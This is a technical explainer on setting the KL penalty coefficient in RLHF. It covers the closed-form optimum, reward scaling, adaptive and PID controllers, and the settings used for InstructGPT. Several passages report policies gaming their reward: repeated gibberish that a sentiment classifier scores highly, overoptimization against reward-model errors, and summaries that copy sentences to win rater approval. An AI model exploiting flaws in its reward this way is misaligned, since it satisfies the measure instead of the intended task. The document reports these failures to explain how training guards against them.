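# Setting the KL penalty coefficient in RLHF: fixed, adaptive and removed

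## What the KL penalty does and what its coefficient sets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Raters compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score new responses. The language model is then trained to increase that score. Researchers call the language model the policy, written π, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Training usually uses a policy gradient algorithm, in which the policy samples some responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer updates the weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Training for mathematics and code often replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0.

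A policy that trains on reward alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from which training started, the reference policy π_ref, and to charge the policy for moving away from it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, early OpenAI work on RLHF for language models, subtracted the charge from the reward:

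R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of KL divergence from the reference model. According to the *Regularization* chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, most implementations as of 2026 still use a penalty of this kind.

### The objective and its optimum

Averaged over the policy's own samples, the log ratio in that formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference:

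KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a model emits one at a time), so the log ratio is a sum over tokens, and a long response can accumulate more nats than a short one. Some papers report KL per response and others per token, and the two numbers can differ by a factor of hundreds.

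The order of the arguments also matters. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is large when the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference, but it adds little penalty when the policy stops producing some of the text the reference would produce. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's samples instead, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of producing any one of them approaches zero.

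Training aims to maximize expected reward minus the penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y sampled from π

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives this as the common objective of RLHF and of training with verifiers, which differ only in where r comes from, and adds that practical algorithms optimize approximations to it. The exact objective has a solution in closed form, and the derivation takes three steps. First, put both terms under one sum and pull out −β:

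J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. So, second, divide it by its total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and call the result π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Third, substitute π* back in. The objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

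The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) to normalize. Z(x) must be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form to control theory of the mid-2000s and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

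Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. Before normalization, the optimal policy gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 × exp(1/β).

| β | Multiplier on B | Probability of B at the optimum | KL to the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
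| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5 the policy still answers wrongly more than half the time, and further training won't improve it. B is about 4.5 times as likely as under the reference, so its penalty is 0.5 × log 4.5, or about 0.75, which leaves a net reward of 0.25. A has become less likely, so its log ratio is negative and its net reward rises from 0 to 0.25 as well. At every optimum of this objective, all responses to a prompt have the same net reward, so the policy gradient is zero.

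The divergence is also far from linear in β. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the divergence by more than five, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 nats.

### The coefficient has no meaning apart from the reward

β appears in π* only through the ratio r/β. Multiply every reward by ten and β by ten, and the optimum stays where it was; multiply the rewards alone, and β = 1 in the example acts as β = 0.1 did. Korbak and colleagues put it by saying that β can be absorbed into r. A coefficient copied from one paper into a run with a different reward model therefore carries no information unless the reward scale comes with it. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt, by contrast, changes nothing at the optimum, because Z(x) grows by the same factor as every weight.

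Researchers standardize rewards to deal with their scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) follows a similar procedure to make runs with different reward models comparable, then uses β = 0.01 and 0.02. Standardizing equalizes the typical spread of rewards across reward models, but not the tails, which the policy reaches when β is small.

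Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, standardizes rewards prompt by prompt, dividing them by their standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward with success rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), or 0.3 in the two-response example. Dividing by it increases the reward gap between A and B from 1 to 3.33. At β = 1, this raises the optimal probability of B from 0.23 to 0.76 and the KL penalty from 0.07 to 1.21 nats. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives the general pattern for the forward KL from the starting policy to the optimum. When β is large, that divergence is about p(1−p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with standardized ones, so standardizing makes it the same, to leading order, for prompts of every difficulty. The divisor also changes during training, because GRPO computes it from the current samples and the success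 rate changes.

Even on a fixed 0/1 reward scale, the same β gives different results with different reference models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the β that would make 90% of responses correct at the optimum. It is about 0.228 for a reference model that succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.455 for one that succeeds half the time. For one already at 90%, β is infinite, which means no training. He recommends specifying the success rate and computing β from it, which requires an estimate of the reference model's own rate.

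*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) describes a looser approach, in which the team chose β ad hoc to bring the KL divergence into a range that looked reasonable. They settled on 0.02 for most runs after trying 0.01 and 0.03.

Notation adds a further hazard, because the same letter stands for different things:

- *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the KL by β, so its coefficient in the usual sense is β/(1 − β).
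- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses β for the inverse and writes the optimum with exp(βr), so there a larger β means a weaker penalty.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, β is the KL coefficient divided by a scale for the noise in annotators' choices, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains.

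### How much divergence a reward can buy

In the two-response example the KL levels off near 2.30 nats, which is −log 0.1. For any 0/1 reward there is a similar limit of −log p, where p is the probability that the reference answers the prompt correctly. A policy that samples only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference, makes each of them 1/p times as likely. The log ratio is then log(1/p) for every answer it gives, so its KL is also log(1/p), or −log p. This is 0.69 nats when the reference is correct half the time, 4.6 when it is correct one time in a hundred and 6.9 when it is correct one time in a thousand.

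Dymetman calls this policy the filtered model and proves that its KL divergence from the reference model, −log p, is the lowest of any policy that gives only correct answers. Any other such policy has a KL of −log p plus its KL divergence from the filtered model. The optimum approaches the filtered model as β falls towards zero. A measured KL well above −log p, averaged over prompts, is thus a sign that the policy has changed more than correctness required. It may have settled on one phrasing or one solution method among the many that would have passed.

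For any positive β, the optimal policy is less than perfectly accurate, because it raises the reference's log-odds of a correct answer by only 1/β. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the remaining errors as a defect of penalizing the whole policy, but they are rare when β is small. With β = 0.04, the log-odds rise by 25, so a reference that succeeds once in a million attempts would, at the optimum, fail about once in 72,000. If a penalty of that size visibly holds back a model trained with a verifier, the cause must be how the penalty alters the gradients over a run of limited length, not the location of the optimum.

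Real models may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman built a toy case with 27 possible three-token sequences, of which a verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The starting model passes 35% of the time. In the policy being trained, the last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy cannot reproduce the filtered model. The optimized policy gave its most likely sequence 37% of the probability at β = 0.5, 63% at 0.2 and 97% at 0.1. Other policies with the same restriction were much closer to the filtered model, but they were less accurate and scored worse on the objective. Dymetman presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction, but it is a reason to doubt that a small penalty preserves variety just because the formula for π* does.

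A reward model with unbounded scores sets no comparable ceiling on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. No set of responses counts as fully correct, so each reduction in β moves the optimum towards rarer and higher-scoring text. A finite vocabulary and a length limit do guarantee that some response scores highest, and a policy that always gave that response would have a KL divergence of −log of the response's probability under the reference model. For a 100-token response whose tokens each have a reference probability of 1%, that is 460 nats, which is too high a limit to rely on in training.

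### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task, because raters judged style and the penalty had to encourage coherence and relevance.

The reward model's range matters because it was trained on a particular kind of text, and its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Strong optimization pushes the policy towards text whose extrapolated scores are too high. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the fair objection that a penalty leaves those errors in place. The policy still maximizes a faulty reward, and the penalty only limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the reference. With a verifier, the penalty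 is much less necessary for this purpose, since a correct check stays correct however far the policy moves. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course, cites the lower risk of overoptimization with verifiable rewards as the reason the KL penalty now plays a smaller part.

The entropy and coherence arguments become clearer when the KL splits into two pieces:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) − E[log π_ref(y|x)]

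H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, and the expectation is over the policy's samples. Penalizing KL therefore rewards both variety and text that is likely under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test that isolates the second effect. They trained a model to write positive continuations of passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward and no KL penalty. It produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding only an entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied but left the score the same, so the reference model was needed to keep the text readable.

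A bug in the same project showed that the reference keeps text fluent but guarantees little else. A code change flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to produce fluent, sexually explicit text from any opening.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty helps preserve variety even when the reward is flawless. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, so the model is no longer useful as a distribution and can't express uncertainty. With 0/1 rewards, every policy that is always right scores the same, whether it produces one solution or thousands, so the reward alone gives no reason to preserve variety. Among these policies, a positive β favors the one that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for correct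 responses, at least if the model is flexible enough to match them.

### The reference policy and the previous policy

RLHF algorithms usually contain a second limit on how much the policy changes, and papers often don't distinguish it clearly from the KL penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, samples a batch of responses from a snapshot of the policy, π_old, and then takes several gradient steps on that batch. To keep the steps small, it computes the ratio π/π_old for each token and clips it to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to push the ratio further. GRPO also uses this clipping. *ETR* (2026) explains that GRPO's objective has one part that limits the step from π_old and another that keeps the policy near π_ref.

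The snapshot moves forward with training and the reference ordinarily stays fixed, so a limit tied to the snapshot restricts how far the policy moves in each round, and only a penalty towards a fixed reference bounds the total distance. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses a KL penalty anchored at the policy that generated the data, with no separate reference. The optimum of each step has the same form as before, with the sampling policy in place of π_ref. If the anchor is reset to the latest policy each round in the two-response example with β = 1, the first round raises B's probability from 0.10 to 0.23, at a KL of 0.07 nats. Every further round multiplies B's odds by e again. After ten rounds B's probability is 0.9996, the same as the optimum for a fixed reference with β = 0.1, and it keeps rising with further rounds.

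Papers are inconsistent in how they name the KL penalty and its reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL to the starting model the "trust region" of RLHF, a term that in PPO's lineage refers to the step from the old policy. Conversely, *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes π_ref for a reference that is typically π_old. The difference matters when reading results. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO baseline collapsed under sparse rewards when the KL term was removed, but the models were trained from scratch and the term, with β = 0.04, measured divergence from the latest sampling snapshot. The experiment therefore supports limiting drift from the policy that generated the current data, rather than the usual penalty on drift from the starting model.

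Setting up the penalty involves several choices besides the value of β. The coefficient can stay fixed or change during training, as in OpenAI's 2019 controller, which adjusted it to hold a KL target. The KL must be estimated from samples, commonly with one of three formulas, k1, k2 or k3. That estimate can go into the reward, as in Ziegler and colleagues' equation, or directly into the loss, and the two placements can produce different gradients from the same estimate. A team can also omit the penalty altogether, as many builders of reasoning models have.

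## OpenAI 2019: a coefficient adjusted to hit a KL target

Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a novel for 24 tokens, and raters chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The other two tasks were to summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, in up to 75 tokens. They trained each policy with PPO on two million sampled responses.

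Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model. The exact objective has only one optimum for a given reward and β, so fully converged runs should have agreed. The most likely explanation is that these runs stopped well before convergence. The differences made experiments hard to interpret, because a policy that has moved further from the starting model usually has a higher reward. If a run with 20,000 human labels beats one with 5,000, the cause may be the extra labels or just the larger KL. In some experiments, the team therefore chose the KL in advance and let β vary until the policy reached it.

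### The controller and its horizon form

After each batch, the controller compares the measured KL with the target and adjusts β:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t × (1 + 0.1 × e_t)

If the target is 6 nats and the KL measured on a batch is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the KL stays at 9, β takes about 35 updates to double. A measured KL of 6.3 nats gives an error of 0.05 and raises β by only 0.5%. The clip prevents one noisy batch from changing β by more than 2%, but a KL of 60 nats then raises β by the same amount as a KL of 7.2.

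The paper calls this a "log-space proportional controller" because each update adds roughly 0.1 × e_t to log β. Log β is therefore a running total of past errors, and it settles only when the KL is at the target, whatever value of β that requires.

Most libraries write the rule differently, with a parameter called the horizon, H:

β ← β × (1 + clip(KL / KL_target − 1, −0.2, 0.2) × n/H)

Here n is the number of responses sampled since the last update. KL/KL_target − 1 is the same relative error as before, so the only change is that n/H replaces the constant 0.1. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the OpenAI code by the company behind the TRL training library, lists a horizon of 10,000. The batch size for the two style tasks was 1,024, which makes n/H 0.1024, almost exactly the paper's constant. The horizon form ties the speed of the controller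 to the number of samples, so smaller batches get proportionally smaller corrections:

| Responses per update | n/H at H = 10,000 | Largest rise in β per update | Updates to double β | Responses to double β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1024 | 2.05% | 34 | about 35,000 |
| 512 | 0.0512 | 1.02% | 68 | about 35,000 |
| 128 | 0.0128 | 0.26% | 271 | about 35,000 |

RL4LMs, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, keeps the original constant of 0.1. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* both use the horizon. The OpenDILab documentation describes n as the "number of training steps taken", which users could misread as optimizer steps. With a horizon of 10,000, a user who therefore passed 1 at each update would need almost 35,000 updates to double β, so the coefficient would be effectively fixed.

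### The 2019 settings and results

The team introduced adaptive control to RLHF in this paper but used it for only two of the four tasks, with a target of 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. Over 24 tokens, those targets average 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Hugging Face's reproduction uses a starting β of 0.15 and a target of 6 for both tasks, instead of the paper's 10 for sentiment. For the two summarization tasks, the team fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

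The style models were trained with 5,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred their continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. Raters also preferred the summarization policies' output to the original model's 96% of the time on TL;DR and 91% on news articles, and to the human-written reference summaries 96% and 84% of the time. But these policies had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. A KL penalty probably does little against copying, because copied sentences are fluent and the starting model already copied some of the time.

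The team ran a separate experiment with a 124-million-parameter model and a sentiment classifier in place of the raters. Since they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the best achievable reward at each KL by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). Reward rose with KL across the whole range, while the samples became less natural. After two million samples, PPO was still well short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The gap is also the best argument for the controller, which aims to hold runs at the same KL. The run with the higher reward is then closer to the optimum, whereas a difference in reward at unequal KLs is hard to interpret.

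The estimate works only at modest divergences. Finding the responses favored by a policy k nats from the reference takes on the order of e^k reference samples, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. PPO's reward kept rising at divergences where the team could no longer compute the optimum.

Far along that curve, the policy writes gibberish. In the run with no penalty, it opened its continuations of three unrelated passages with the same repeated words. The reward doesn't indicate when text stops being readable, so someone has to read samples and decide what KL is acceptable.

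### PPO's adaptive penalty of 2017

The idea of steering β came from PPO itself. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed clipping as the main way to limit each update and offered an adaptive KL penalty as an alternative. They argued that a single β rarely suits different problems, or even one problem from start to finish. Their rule has two steps:

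1. Take several gradient steps on the penalized objective, then measure d, the average KL(π_old‖π) between the policy before the update and the policy after it.
2. If d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β. If it is above 1.5 times the target, double it. Otherwise leave β alone.

The 2017 rule can double β in one update, while the 2019 controller takes about 35 updates. Sudden changes in β are workable under the 2017 rule because it measures KL from the previous policy, so an update that went too far doesn't count against the next one. The 2019 version measures KL from a frozen reference, so once the policy has overshot, the measured KL stays high until training pulls the policy back. The 2017 target was also much smaller, at around 0.01 nats per update, compared with a total of 6 to 10 nats in 2019.

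The KL from the original model is easy to confuse with the KL from the previous policy. Hugging Face's reproduction describes the 2019 controller as responding to the KL from the previous policy, but the paper defines it against the original model.

Schulman and colleagues tested fixed and adaptive KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the KL target. The fixed penalty scored between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on its coefficient β, and clipping reached 0.82. The best adaptive score was only 0.02 above the best fixed score, a smaller difference than changing the target or β made within either method. Adaptive control therefore had no large advantage in the setting where it was introduced, though these scores carry over to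 language models only loosely because they came from small networks controlling simulated robots.

### Holding the distance and letting β float

A KL target turns the penalty into a constraint. The problem becomes to maximize expected reward while keeping KL(π‖π_ref) at or below some limit κ, and the standard method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

L(π, β) = E[r(x, y)] − β (KL(π‖π_ref) − κ)

For any given β, the policy that maximizes L also maximizes the ordinary penalized objective, since βκ doesn't depend on the policy. The method then adjusts β in the direction of the violation:

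β ← max(0, β + η (KL(π‖π_ref) − κ))

where η is a step size. The 2019 controller makes the same correction by multiplying instead of adding, which keeps β positive. If training converges, both arrive at the β whose optimal policy has a KL of κ.

The main benefit of a KL target is that it works regardless of the reward scale. In the earlier two-response example, a target of 0.41 nats leads to β = 0.5 when the rewards are 0 and 1. When the rewards are 0 and 10, it leads to β = 5 and the same policy. A team can therefore keep its KL target when it switches to a new reward model.

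Adjusting β to hit a KL target gives up a stable exchange rate between reward and divergence. With β fixed at 0.1, an extra nat of KL is worth taking whenever it adds more than 0.1 of reward, throughout the run. Under a controller, that threshold changes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the same β had produced different KL values at different model sizes, so its experiments adjusted β to target a KL of 0.15. In one set of results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, β had a median of 0.13 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, a factor of about 155. The controller made runs of different sizes easier to compare, and the main findings also held with a fixed coefficient.

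A target can also be out of reach. In the two-response example, no optimal policy has a KL above 2.30 nats, so a controller with a target of 6 nats would keep lowering β. After 1,000 updates at the maximum rate, β would be less than two billionths of its starting value. If the policy then drifted past 6 nats for another reason, such as gradient noise, β would need another 1,000 updates to recover. Control engineers call this windup and usually remedy it by putting a floor and a ceiling on the adjusted quantity, but the 2019 formula puts neither on β.

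A milder form of the same problem affects ordinary runs. Every policy starts at a KL of zero, below any target, so the controller begins by weakening the penalty. If β starts at 0.15 and the policy takes 100 updates to approach 6 nats, β can fall to 0.02 by then. The penalty is therefore close to its weakest when the policy crosses the target, and β needs about 100 updates at the maximum rate to return to 0.15.

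Hugging Face's reproduction had this kind of overshoot. PyTorch and TensorFlow implement the Adam optimizer slightly differently, and with the same settings PyTorch's version takes larger steps early in training. On GPT-2 XL this caused spikes in KL, and with one seed the KL reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the listed target of 6. The controller adjusted the coefficient too slowly to prevent the spike.

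*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where adjusting the coefficient seems to have done harm. The paper compares PPO, using the 2019 controller, with its own method, which fits the policy directly to a target distribution. On a 125-million-parameter model, PPO's reward under adaptive control began to fall midway through training. According to the paper, the policy had moved far from the starting model and the KL term had grown until it outweighed the reward, so the optimizer was by then mostly reducing the divergence. With no KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL.

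That explanation fits how the controller works, but there is little evidence for it. The test used one seed and one small model, and it compared adaptive control against using no penalty. Without a run at a fixed β, it can't separate the effect of adapting the coefficient from the effect of having one. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability in PPO without the controller, and they found PPO steadier on larger models. At 6 billion parameters, PPO controlled KL slightly better than their own method did.

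In practice, some teams have supervised the controller. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) used TRL's PPO with adaptive control to train Llama 2 7B to write in combinations of styles. They searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because in their experience large divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. If the controller had reliably held its target, they would not have needed to discard runs, and the starting value would have been unimportant, as Schulman and colleagues said it was for their much faster rule. At TRL's default batch size of 128 responses, β takes at least 271 updates to double, so a poor starting value can affect a large part of a run.

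### Choosing the target

Adaptive control replaces the choice of β with the choice of a KL target, but the 2019 targets are totals for a whole response, so how tightly they constrain each token depends on the response's length. A target of 6 nats over 24 tokens allows an average of 0.25 nats per token. Zhu and colleagues used the same target for answers of up to 128 tokens in their experiments on StackExchange questions, which allows less than 0.05 nats per token in a full-length answer. For a 1,000-token response, 6 nats would allow almost no change to the typical token, and the target would have to be 250 to allow 0.25 nats per token.

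If responses get longer during training, a fixed target for total KL becomes stricter. A per-token target avoids this, but it allows more total KL in longer responses, and a policy can lower its per-token average by padding a response with text the reference model would also have written.

The target is also an average over prompts. A batch that averages 6 nats may contain some prompts where the policy has barely moved and others where it is 20 nats away. Because one β applies to every prompt, the controller can't raise the penalty for the second group without raising it for the first.

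### Deletion from TRL, PID control and newer schedules

For several years TRL used adaptive control by default. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.11.0 lists a starting coefficient of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. It also lists a separate setting, target_kl, with a default of 1.0, for an optional check that stops PPO's passes over a batch early. The developers then replaced the old PPO trainer with a rewritten one, as the release notes in *Major and breaking changes* record. The new trainer did not include the adaptive controller.

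According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, practice has returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL term. As an example of current code, he cites open-instruct, a post-training codebase that fixes β at 0.05. Standardized rewards are probably part of the reason, since they remove much of the variation in reward scale that made a fixed coefficient hard to reuse.

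Where controllers survive, several have become more elaborate. Lambert traces the engineering approach to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who in 2020 applied PID control to the penalty multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative: the correction combines the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. *Pixelis* (2026), on a model that reasons over images, uses this version:

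β_{t+1} = clip(β_t × [1 + 0.30 e_t + 0.05 I_t + 0.10 (e_t − e_{t−1})], 0.001, 100)

Here e_t is the per-token KL minus a target of 0.15, and I_t is the running sum of these errors, kept between −5 and 5. The controller is meant to keep the KL between 0.10 and 0.20. The limits on β and I_t guard against windup, and a moving average smooths the KL before the controller uses it.

The derivative term is the most useful addition. In the 2019 rule, log β is a sum of past errors, so β keeps rising while the KL is above target, even if the KL is falling fast. The differences e_t − e_{t−1} add up over many updates to roughly the current error. This gives log β a component that shrinks as soon as the KL starts to fall, which should reduce overshoot. *Pixelis* reports faster settling and less overshoot than with a purely proportional rule, using gains chosen to keep overshoot below 10%. There are three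 gains to tune instead of the 2019 rule's one. *Pixelis* found the same gains adequate for two training methods at 8 billion parameters and advises retuning them at other sizes.

*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, is closer to the 2019 rule. It multiplies β by exp(α(KL − KL_target)), where α sets how fast β changes, and keeps the result within bounds. For small errors, exp(z) is about 1 + z, so this is nearly the same rule with an absolute error instead of a relative one.

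Other recent methods vary β without a KL target. *OThink-MR1* (2025) starts with a small coefficient and increases it with the training step, instead of using a constant such as 0.04. Its rationale is that a strong penalty restricts exploration early in training, while a weak one lets the policy become unstable later. *expo* (2026) multiplies a base β by a smooth, bounded function of the share of correct answers in the batch. The bounds keep the penalty from vanishing on hard batches or growing too large on easy ones.

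*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts β in DPO. For each preference pair, the method estimates the policies that a slightly larger and a slightly smaller β would produce, then chooses one of those two values or the current β. The average of the chosen values across the batch becomes the baseline β for the next step.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adapts the KL coefficient for a different reason. It rewards a student model with the log ratio between a teacher model after reinforcement learning and the same teacher before it. By the formula for the optimum, that ratio equals the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, minus a constant. Neither the reward nor β can be recovered from the two checkpoints, so the scale of the student's reward is unknown and no coefficient chosen in advance can suit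 every pair of models. The method therefore adjusts the student's coefficient during training according to the sign of the average reward.

None of these four methods fixes how far the policy ends up from its reference, so they don't provide the matched comparisons that the 2019 controller was built for. They have to be justified by better training instead, which is harder to show than it seems. *expo* points out that its method reduces to GRPO with a rescaled β if its accuracy function is constant. A schedule with a better average coefficient than the baseline will therefore beat the baseline even if the variation contributes nothing, so a fair test has to tune the fixed β as well.

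## Summarization and InstructGPT: a fixed coefficient inside the reward

Two later OpenAI projects kept the KL penalty from the 2019 work but held β constant, as that work had already done for its summarization tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, with β = 0.05 in both main runs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) produced InstructGPT by applying the method to GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters and to all kinds of customer prompts, with β = 0.02. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit of putting the KL penalty in the reward mainly to the InstructGPT paper.

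### How the values were chosen

Both projects used a model they had fine-tuned on human-written examples as the reference. Stiennon and colleagues justify having a penalty much as Ziegler and colleagues did, but give no reason for choosing a coefficient of 0.05. Ouyang and colleagues tested their choice by training policies with different coefficients and having people rate the responses. Ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The policy with β = 0 did badly even though these runs also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, which held it near its old behavior.

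The two coefficients are easier to compare than most because both reward models were trained with the same loss function. This loss makes the difference between two scores equal to the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so a response that scores one unit higher should win 73% of comparisons. Both teams shifted the scores so that human-written responses averaged zero, and neither reports rescaling them. β is therefore the number of nats of preference needed to offset one nat of divergence. At 0.05, one unit of reward offsets 20 nats of divergence from the reference policy, and at 0.02 it offsets 50.

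These penalties are weak. At β = 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of a response whose reward is one unit higher by e^20, or about 485 million. A policy trained on a few hundred thousand samples is unlikely to reach that optimum, so its final divergence depends on the learning rate and run length as well as on β.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to use the penalty to stop the model from losing older skills, but it failed. On the reading test SQuADv2, with no worked examples in the prompt, PPO had lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 64.3 to 43.7. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they used the original GPT-3 as the reference and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, another reading test, never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text worked much better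 and raised the large model's SQuADv2 score to 59.9. The penalty probably failed because it covers only the policy's responses to the RLHF prompts, so it constrains behavior on other tasks only indirectly.

### The penalty token by token

The reward equation applies to a whole response, but PPO treats each token as a separate action with its own reward. Every token receives −β log(π/π_ref), calculated from the two models' probabilities for that token. The last token also receives the reward model's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes this as the usual arrangement in 2026.

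PPO then needs to know whether each token did better or worse than expected. A second network, the value network, predicts at each position how much reward is still to come. Writing R_t for the reward at token t and V_t for the prediction just before it, the surprise at that token is

δ_t = R_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

and the advantage, which decides how strongly the update raises or lowers the token's probability, is

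A_t = δ_t + λ A_{t+1}

with V and A equal to zero after the last token. This is generalized advantage estimation without discounting, so later rewards count in full. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

Suppose a three-token response scores 1.0, β is 0.05, and the value network predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Token | log(π/π_ref) | Penalty term | Score | R_t | δ_t | A_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
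| 1 | 2.0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rewards add up to 0.87, which is the score minus 0.05 times the total log ratio of 2.6. The second token is less likely under the policy than under the reference, so its penalty term slightly increases the reward. All three advantages are positive, so the update makes every token more likely. With no penalty and the same predictions, the advantages would have been 0.47, 0.39 and 0.20.

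The first token's advantage includes the later tokens' penalties. If the third token had a log ratio of 9 instead of 1, its penalty would be 0.45 and the advantages would be −0.02, −0.02 and −0.25. The update would then discourage the first two tokens as well, because they led to a token where the policy departs sharply from the reference. A penalty on the whole response should have this effect, since early tokens influence how far later ones diverge.

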